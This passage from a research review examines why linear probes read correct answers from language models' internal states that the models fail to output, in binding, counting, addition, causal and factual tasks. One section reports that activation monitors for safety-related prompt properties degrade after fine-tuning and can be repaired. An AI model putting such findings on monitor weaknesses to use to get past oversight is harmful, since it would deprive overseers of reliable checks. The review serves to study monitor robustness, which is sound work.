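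Ravulapalli and Chadha trained probes to detect bindings at a fixed middle layer in Pythia models of five sizes. Probe accuracy stayed near the 16.7% baseline throughout training in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but rose to between 65% and 71% in those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion.

In their second implementation, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B rose from 26% to 97%, and its lead over the model's accuracy grew by about 18 points with each tenfold increase in training. They found no sign that the probe started to improve before the model's answers did, but the probe already beat the baseline at the first checkpoint, so they could not tell when its improvement began.

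Information that a probe finds in a middle layer can also disappear before the last layer. In Pythia-1.4B, a probe always placed on the last layer reached only about 38%, and its gap to the best layer grew to 32 points over training. As with any drop in a layer curve, the binding may have been lost or may only have become harder for a linear probe to read. Comparing the final state with the logits can't detect such a loss, because the loss would occur before the final state.

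Steering Pythia-1.4B towards the correct answer already worked by training step 8,000, so the later gains from steering towards the probe's answer probably came mainly from that answer being correct more often. In Pythia-6.9B, both kinds of steering kept improving.

| Training step | Errors | Corrected: probe's answer | Random direction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 221 | 18 | 5 | 29 |
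| 8,000 | 214 | 35 | 7 | 98 |
| 143,000 | 182 | 100 | 15 | 159 |

The larger model apparently became easier to steer as well, though the researchers steered at different layers at different checkpoints. Steering lowered its accuracy from 20.1% to 19.0% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.1% to 59.7% at the final checkpoint, after accounting for right answers that steering made wrong.

### Fine-tuning, and probes that go out of date

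OLMo-2-7B has public checkpoints from before and after each stage of its fine-tuning. The largest change came in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate example responses. Its errors fell from 194 to 58 per 400 prompts, and probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3%. The next two stages, training on preferences between responses and then reinforcement learning, reduced errors only to 48 and left probe accuracy about the same.

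Reinforcement learning on coding problems had the opposite effect on a version of Olmo 3 7B. The score of a probe trained at the start and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4% during the model's training. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss of binding information came from using an old probe on a changed model. The remaining drop could mean that the model held less of this information, or held it in a less linear form.

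In another analysis of this training, the refitted probe showed no trend over 2,400 steps, while the model's accuracy on lists of ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%. The two results for refitted probes don't agree, so it is unclear whether the bindings stayed equally readable while the answers got worse.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes more broadly. The probes detected four safety-related properties of prompts, such as whether a prompt contained personal data, in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. After the models were fine-tuned, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. Only 1% to 3% lost that much after the weights were stored with less precision, which changes the model much less.

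Retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of their lost performance in the 42 cases that Duan checked. In a larger set of tests, he instead mapped the fine-tuned model's activations back to the original model's, using unlabeled pairs of activations from the same prompts. This repaired all 111 outdated probes, though a probe only had to regain half of what it had lost or reach an AUROC of 0.70 to count as repaired. Fine-tuning evidently moved most of the information about these properties rather than removing it. The bindings in Olmo 3 recovered less completely.

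Other researchers can't yet check much of the work on bindings. Ravulapalli and Chadha's public release lacks the saved states and logits from the decoder comparison, the data behind the error groups and steering counts, and the raw results for the fine-tuned models. Summary figures for OLMo-2 suggest that probe accuracy rises during pretraining in that model too, but the code that produced them is missing, so it is unclear how the researchers chose the layers.

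### Values the model has to compute

The lists of pairs state every answer outright. When a model has to work out a value, a probe may find only the value that the text started with. On the boxes task, probes read a box's initial contents with 0.54 to 0.87 accuracy, but its current contents with only 0.00 to 0.29. Kim and Schuster had found the same weakness in the early study by Li, Nye and Andreas. If the model never computed the current contents, then the right answer was neither lost nor outscored.

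Ravulapalli and Chadha had similar difficulty when they probed four code models for a variable's final value in real Python programs. None of the four probes clearly beat guessing among the values that appear in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time, though the best probe was 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among all ten possible values.

Restating the decoded value also had less of an advantage over restating a wrong value than it had on lists of pairs. In the clearest case, the decoded value scored 0.49 and a wrong value scored 0.33, and even wrong values corrected errors in every model. On a third task, predicting what short functions return, the models made only 7 to 12 errors each, below the planned minimum of 40, so the test was inconclusive.

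The exception was a simpler task in which six models followed a variable through short Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, the probe found the right one six to nine times as often as the present-set baseline. But the probe did not beat the model's logits for any of the six, and in 29% to 41% of cases the value it recovered was the model's second choice. In these errors, the right answer seems more likely to have been outscored than to have been lost before the output.

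## Does the gap between decoding and answering appear in other tasks?

Probes are also more accurate than models' answers on causal questions, counting, addition and factual recall. In most of these tasks, the model has to work out or remember the answer rather than look it up in a list. Researchers explain the gap differently in each case, and some explanations have much better support than others.

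### Causal questions that contradict common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 yes-or-no questions about texts that contradict common sense, such as a description of an imaginary world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer follows the text, even though the models' training data implies the opposite. Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe and chose its layer using only questions whose answers agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to the 80 test questions. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

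Ding and Zhang conclude that the models hold the answer the text supports but fall back on common sense when they reply. The scores don't fit this explanation well. Common sense is supposed to give the wrong answer to all 80 questions, so a model that always fell back on it would score close to 0%. A model that always answered "no" would score 52.5%, which is the top of the observed range.

The probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels partly coincide with the format of the question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the format. The probe's high score on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters makes this more plausible. Ding and Zhang therefore wrote six controlled sets of texts that separate causes from correlations. On these texts, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model itself were both always right, so the results provide no evidence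 of a gap. When two of the sets were left out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every question correctly.

Interventions on Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed results. For 30 pairs of ordinary questions ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?"), erasing one direction from the model's activations removed 96% of the difference between its output probabilities for the two versions. Pushing the activations along that direction changed accuracy on the contradictory questions by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole vector at layer 27 with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 errors, more than the controls did. But layer 27 is so close to the end of the 28-layer model that this patch largely copies the other question's answer.

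Changing the answer format gave better evidence without a probe. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on the ordinary yes-or-no question in this test, but 98.8% when it chose between two labelled options, one with an arrow from cause to effect and one with the arrow reversed. Replacing "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false" did not close the gap. The model can evidently extract the direction of the arrow from the text, but choosing between two arrows may be easier than judging whether a single causal claim is true.

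### Counting repeated words

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet linear probes at the last token predicted the correct count almost perfectly (R² above 0.99 from the first layer onwards in the smaller model). Venkatesh attributes the errors to a late feedforward block that overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong number.

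In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed 12 before this block and 8 after it, so it gave no sign that the block replaced a correct 10. Setting the block's output to zero never corrected a wrong answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15.

The explanation works better for Llama-3.2-3B. When Venkatesh replaced the late block's output with its average output on lists of ten different words, the model answered 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 10, 11, 12 and 15 words. Separating the words with commas instead of spaces also made this model count ten apples correctly.

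The probes may have detected the length of the list rather than a count of repeated words. Venkatesh trained them on 13 lists, one for each length from 3 to 15, in which every word was the same, so the number of repetitions always equalled the length. Qwen2.5-3B may have relied on length too. It counted ten apples correctly, but still answered 10 when one of the ten words was "banana".

### A count that the output layer does not read

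Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, tests counting with questions such as how many cats there are in a passage that also mentions dogs. The passages vary in length and in how many other animals they mention, which separates count from length. In Qwen3-8B, a probe at layer 2 gave the right number 98.7% of the time, but the model itself was right only 13.7% of the time when choosing among the digits 1 to 9, where guessing gives 11%.

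Garcia argues that the gap arises because the direction that encodes the count is nearly perpendicular to the output matrix's rows for the digits. The cosines between them were at most 0.032 at every layer, and on average no larger than for random directions. The table shows what happened when Garcia changed different parts of the model.

| Change | Choosing among nine digits | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
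| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrain the output rows for the nine digits | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tune part of the attention weights | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Raise the logit of the digit that the probe names | 98.7% | 72.4% |

Retraining the nine output rows amounts to training a linear probe on the final vector. Its 60.7% accuracy shows that the final vector contained usable information that the original rows missed. But the probe at layer 2 reached 98.7%, so the output rows are probably only part of the problem. Changing attention produced a larger gain, which also suggests that part of the problem lies in earlier layers, though fine-tuning on counting may have taught the model to count better as well as to pass on a count it already had.

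The retrained rows failed completely in free writing because the digits also have to outscore every non-digit token, such as a space or a line break. Garcia found that the digits' rows are shorter than average, which puts them at a disadvantage. Tripling their length without changing their direction raised accuracy over the whole vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%.

A wide angle between a count direction and the output rows is not a fault in itself. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the directions for digits turned towards the output rows only over the last quarter of the network. Holding the activations fixed along the count direction did not change the models' answers, so a count can be decoded along a direction that the answer does not depend on, as with the calendar-date probes of Fadnavis and colleagues. Qwen3-8B is unusual because the angle stays wide up to the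 last layer.

*RepProbe* (2026) reports a similar gap when models count repeated actions in videos. Its probe reads the same final vector as the output layer but gives the count far more accurately than the model does. The model's answers cluster on a few numbers, whatever the true count is. *RepProbe* argues that the output layer could use any count that a linear probe finds in this vector, because both are linear. Some linear output layer could, but the model's own has fixed weights that must serve its whole vocabulary. The logits might also still contain the count, as in Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-option example, while a constant preference for certain numbers determines the answer.

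### Counting objects and adding numbers

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tested four models on computer-generated pictures of one to nine objects. The models' average accuracy ranged from 26% for InternVL2-1B to 82% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the overall mean was 54%. Three of the four types of probe scored above 80% on F1, a measure close to accuracy when all counts are equally common, so they must have found the correct count in roughly half or more of the cases the models got wrong. These scores are somewhat too high because the researchers used the test pictures to choose each probe's best layer.

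They also compared probes for the true count with probes for the model's answer, and found that the two used largely different directions. They call this "misalignment" and suggest that it explains the errors. But this is weak evidence because, as with the date probes, directions can differ this much by chance.

Steering InternVL2-1B from its own answer towards the correct count raised accuracy from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two others. Steering in random directions did not help. But the researchers supplied the correct count, so the model may not have already represented it.

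Their practical method avoids this problem. They use a probe to flag likely errors, then tell the model its answer is wrong and ask again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. InternVL2-4B gained the most, from 34.6% to 50.2%, but asking it again about every picture worked slightly better (50.9%). So at least some of the benefit comes from the second attempt rather than the probe.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found this gap in addition problems. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and trained probes at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct result. They selected the sums so that the model got this digit right half the time. The best probes were over 90% accurate in the last layers, so they must have predicted the correct digit in at least 80% of the cases where the model got it wrong.

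A probe might achieve this by reading the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues tested this possibility at layer 5, where other probes could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly. Probes for the result did well only at much later layers, which suggests that they depend on the model's own computation. Sun and colleagues think these probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information about the result than reading a clean copy of the right answer.

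In this test, a probe flagged wrong steps in the model's written solutions to word problems, and the model was then prompted to redo them, with no edits to its activations. This corrected at most 21 of 178 flagged errors. The new prompt did not include the decoded digit, so the test shows only how rarely a second attempt succeeds without it.

### A layout that the model does not carry forward

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied information that a model picks up from the prompt without being told it. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a hidden grid and gave models the sequence of words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring points. As the walk continued, the distances between the words' vectors came to match their distances in the grid.

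Four open models could continue the walk when it appeared as the start of their own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though their vectors reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

In a harder test, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and had to apply it to a new word. They were right about 40% of the time on the smaller grid and generally did worse on the larger one. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule from examples. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. This suggests the layout did not reach where the model needed it, which is a different problem from an output layer that fails to read it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning,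 did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

The models may not have had a usable map at all, although Lepori and colleagues describe the layout as encoded but "inert". The grid appears when researchers average each word's vectors over part of the walk and compare the averages. Words that are neighbours in the grid often occur close together in the walk, so their vectors could become similar just because attention mixes in information about recent words. The study did not use a probe to test whether any single vector contains a word's place in the grid, or edit the vectors to see whether the answers changed.

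### Facts from training

*Inside-Out* (2025) looks for hidden knowledge of facts that models learned in training. It tests whether a probe on a model's internal vectors ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than the model's outputs do. The probe did better in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of fact. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

The size of the gap depends on how one questions the model. Asking whether a proposed answer is true ranked answers better than any other output-based measure, which is why the gap for Llama is small. A model can therefore recognise some answers that it is unlikely to produce, and these seem hidden only if one judges the model by what it produces.

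*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe could classify a false answer as true when the answer draws on real facts about its subject. Ravulapalli and colleagues point out that this objection does not apply to their lists, whose pairs are new in every prompt. For similar reasons, it does little to weaken the counting and addition results.

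### Errors that probes detect but steering does not correct

Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two negative steering results, both from 2026. Roy and colleagues found that steering failed to correct hallucinations that probes could detect, and Basu and colleagues reported a similar failure on a clinical task.

Ravulapalli and colleagues, whose own steering corrected many binding errors, suggest several reasons for the difference, including that they steered toward the particular answer the probe had decoded instead of using one direction for all questions. This explanation makes sense when there are many possible answers, because a general "correct answer" direction does not specify which one is right. El-Shangiti and colleagues also chose a separate direction for each pair of counts, and their steering worked. But the explanation can't account for why Ding and Zhang's steering had so little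 effect, since one direction is enough to choose between "yes" and "no". Ravulapalli and colleagues did not repeat the two negative studies with their own method, so it remains unclear whether the method or the task made the difference.

### Files that coding agents open but do not edit

AI agents that fix software can fail in a way that looks similar. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that, across 11,583 attempts to fix code repositories, failed attempts found 68% of the files that needed changes and edited 55%, while successful attempts found 81% and edited 74%. In 27% of the failures, the agent opened a required file but never edited it.

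An agent that opens a file without editing it may not have understood what to change, or may have decided to fix the problem elsewhere, so these cases do not show that it had the information and failed to use it. In a separate set of runs with the open model gpt-oss-20B, 28% ended without any edit. On lists of pairs, a probe found the right answer in 73% of the same model's errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha stress that the repository runs and the lists are separate experiments, and they leave open whether missed edits are related to binding errors. Their public release also lacks the raw data behind the repository figures. As a next step, they propose a direct test that would probe an agent during a real task, for example when it reads a name in the code and then makes the wrong edit.
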